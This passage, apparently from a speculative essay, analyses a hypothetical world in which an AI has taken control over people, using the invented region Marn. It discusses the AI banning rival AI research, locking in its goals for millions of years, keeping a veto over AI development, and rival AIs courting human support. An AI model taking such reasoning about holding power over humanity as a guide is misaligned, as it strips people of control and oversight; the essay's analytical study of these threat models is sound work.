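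Marn would resemble Iraq more than West Germany in that last respect. An AI could inspect far better than the United Nations did, so it would be less likely to mistake an empty laboratory for a full one. But no inspection can establish that a people will never want something in the future. If Marn's leaders also let the AI wonder whether they had a hidden laboratory, perhaps to get better terms, they would be taking the same gamble as Saddam against a much stronger opponent.

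### Waiting until a rival is harmless

The limits could end without any promise from people if the AI in control became so strong that it no longer mattered to it whether they built a rival. This is plausible if the AI guards the routes off Earth, because a rival would be less dangerous to a mature AI than to one in its first months.

Marn's people would gain a great deal, since they could reopen the data centre, build minds cleverer than their own and use them to solve problems the AI had left alone. But they would not regain power, because the AI would lift the ban only when a rival no longer gave them any power over it. After maturity, the dilemma therefore still counts against returning power, but much less against granting autonomy.

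A lenient AI might still keep part of the ban to protect Marn's people. But the danger to them is a stronger reason to help people build safely, or to let each region decide whether to accept the risk, than to forbid all research forever.

Marn would have trouble knowing when to end the ban, because an AI could say "not yet" at every review. The charter could tie the end of the ban to something people can check. A mature AI that used a millionth of the sun's output would give off about as much heat as 3,000 Earths, and Marn's astronomers could see that with an infrared telescope. They could use the heat to work out how large the AI had grown, but not whether its guards were good enough, and the AI itself might have honest doubts about that.

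### How long an unwilling AI could wait

Human empires usually lose the will or the ability to enforce their rules, because rulers die, their heirs disagree, and subjects find new weapons. An AI might face none of these problems. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, would make it possible to preserve a set of goals far into the future and run institutions that competently pursue them. They think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

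The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy digital information exactly. If an institution's goals are stored in many copies, any that change can be found by comparison and repaired, so the goals need not drift as a dynasty's beliefs do. AI systems can interpret the stored goals in new situations, and fresh copies of the original systems can check whether the ones now in charge still agree with them. If the institution also held most of the world's economic and military power, it could put down a rebellion. It would remain exposed to things it could not control, such as a stronger alien civilisation.

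This kind of lock-in could end any hope that an AI's successors would be kinder than the AI. The Allies' policy towards Germany changed in a few years because governments, voters and circumstances changed, but under an AI in control, perhaps only circumstances would change. Whether that is bad for Marn depends on what the AI locks in. A ban on rivals is only a means to its other goals. If it locks in those goals, along with some weight on human freedom, it will drop the ban once the ban is no longer worth the loss of freedom. If it locks in the ban itself, perhaps because it distrusts its own later judgement, the ban could remain a billion years after the danger has passed. A cautious AI might easily make that mistake in its first weeks, when a rival would be most dangerous and it would have the least time to think.

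An AI that could keep a goal unchanged for a million years could use the same techniques to bind itself, for just as long, to a promise that benefits people.

### Shared rule with a veto over AI

If the AI offered people a binding vote on Mercury and much else beyond the Earth, and kept only a veto over AI development, the two sides would share rule in the sense that each could block the other on some subjects. West Germany was in roughly this position after 1955, sovereign in most matters but bound in a few.

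A rough calculation suggests that the risk of people building a rival gives the AI less reason to refuse them resources than it might seem. Suppose the AI gives people a share h of everything it owns, and they are certain to use it to build a rival and go to war. If the rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, the AI loses h through the gift and, on average, another h(1 − h) through the war. If h is a thousandth, the gift takes 0.1% of the AI's resources and the war takes an average of 0.0999%. The risk of a rival therefore at most doubles the AI's expected loss, so its veto over AI development, even if it worked perfectly, would prevent no more than about half of that loss.

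An AI that refused such an offer would therefore be refusing mainly because it wanted the resources for itself, and only secondarily because of the rival. The calculation leaves out the destruction a war would cause. It also fails if a small force can win by surprise, or if the AI is young enough that one discovery could overturn its lead, because the risk can then be many times larger than the gift.

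Sharing rule would also lead to disputes over what the veto covered. Mercury's metal could become solar panels or chips, so an AI that wanted to overrule Marn on Mercury might say that the plan was really about AI. Somebody would have to settle these disputes, and whoever did would hold much of the power.

They would also need something to stop the AI from ignoring the agreement, which people cannot do themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that the leading powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself. An AI in control could create one alone, made up of AI systems whose only goal was to uphold the agreement, and give it enough force to protect people's share from both sides. This would resolve the dilemma, because people would hold power that did not depend on their ability to build anything dangerous.

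The AI would in effect have built a rival to itself. It could choose this rival's goals, unlike those of one built in Marn, but it would have to make sure the institution understood the agreement as it did and would never grow beyond it. It would take this risk only for people it cared about a good deal more than a billionth. Marn's people would have their power back, but they could not confirm this because they could not read the institution's goals. They would have to take the arrangement largely on trust.

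### Several AIs that want human support

If more than one AI held power, they might need human support as the occupiers needed allies, and each might offer people better terms than the others to get it. Austria, which the same four powers occupied, recovered its independence in 1955 partly because neither side in the Cold War would let the other control the country. It became neutral, and the treaty that restored its independence barred it from having nuclear weapons.

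A very small partner can matter when two rivals are evenly matched. If two AIs settled their disputes by votes weighted by resources, and one had 49%, the other 49% and humanity 2%, any two of the three could outvote the third. People would then have as much voting power as either AI. In the early years they might also be able to sell things such as labour, power stations or information about the other side's projects.

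This would probably not bring back the freedom to build a superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but together they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Two rival AIs would likewise share an interest in keeping anyone else from building a superintelligence. One of them might still lend Marn powerful AI systems for use against the other but control when they were used, as the United States did with the nuclear weapons it stationed in West Germany.

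Competition also brings the danger of war, in which Marn could lose far more than its freedom. Humanity's bargaining position could also vanish quickly. If one AI's share rose from 49% to 51%, humanity's 2% would no longer decide anything, and the AI that had sought its support would no longer need it. The two AIs could also end humanity's influence at any time by agreeing to merge or to divide the world between them, and they might give up less that way than by bidding for human support.
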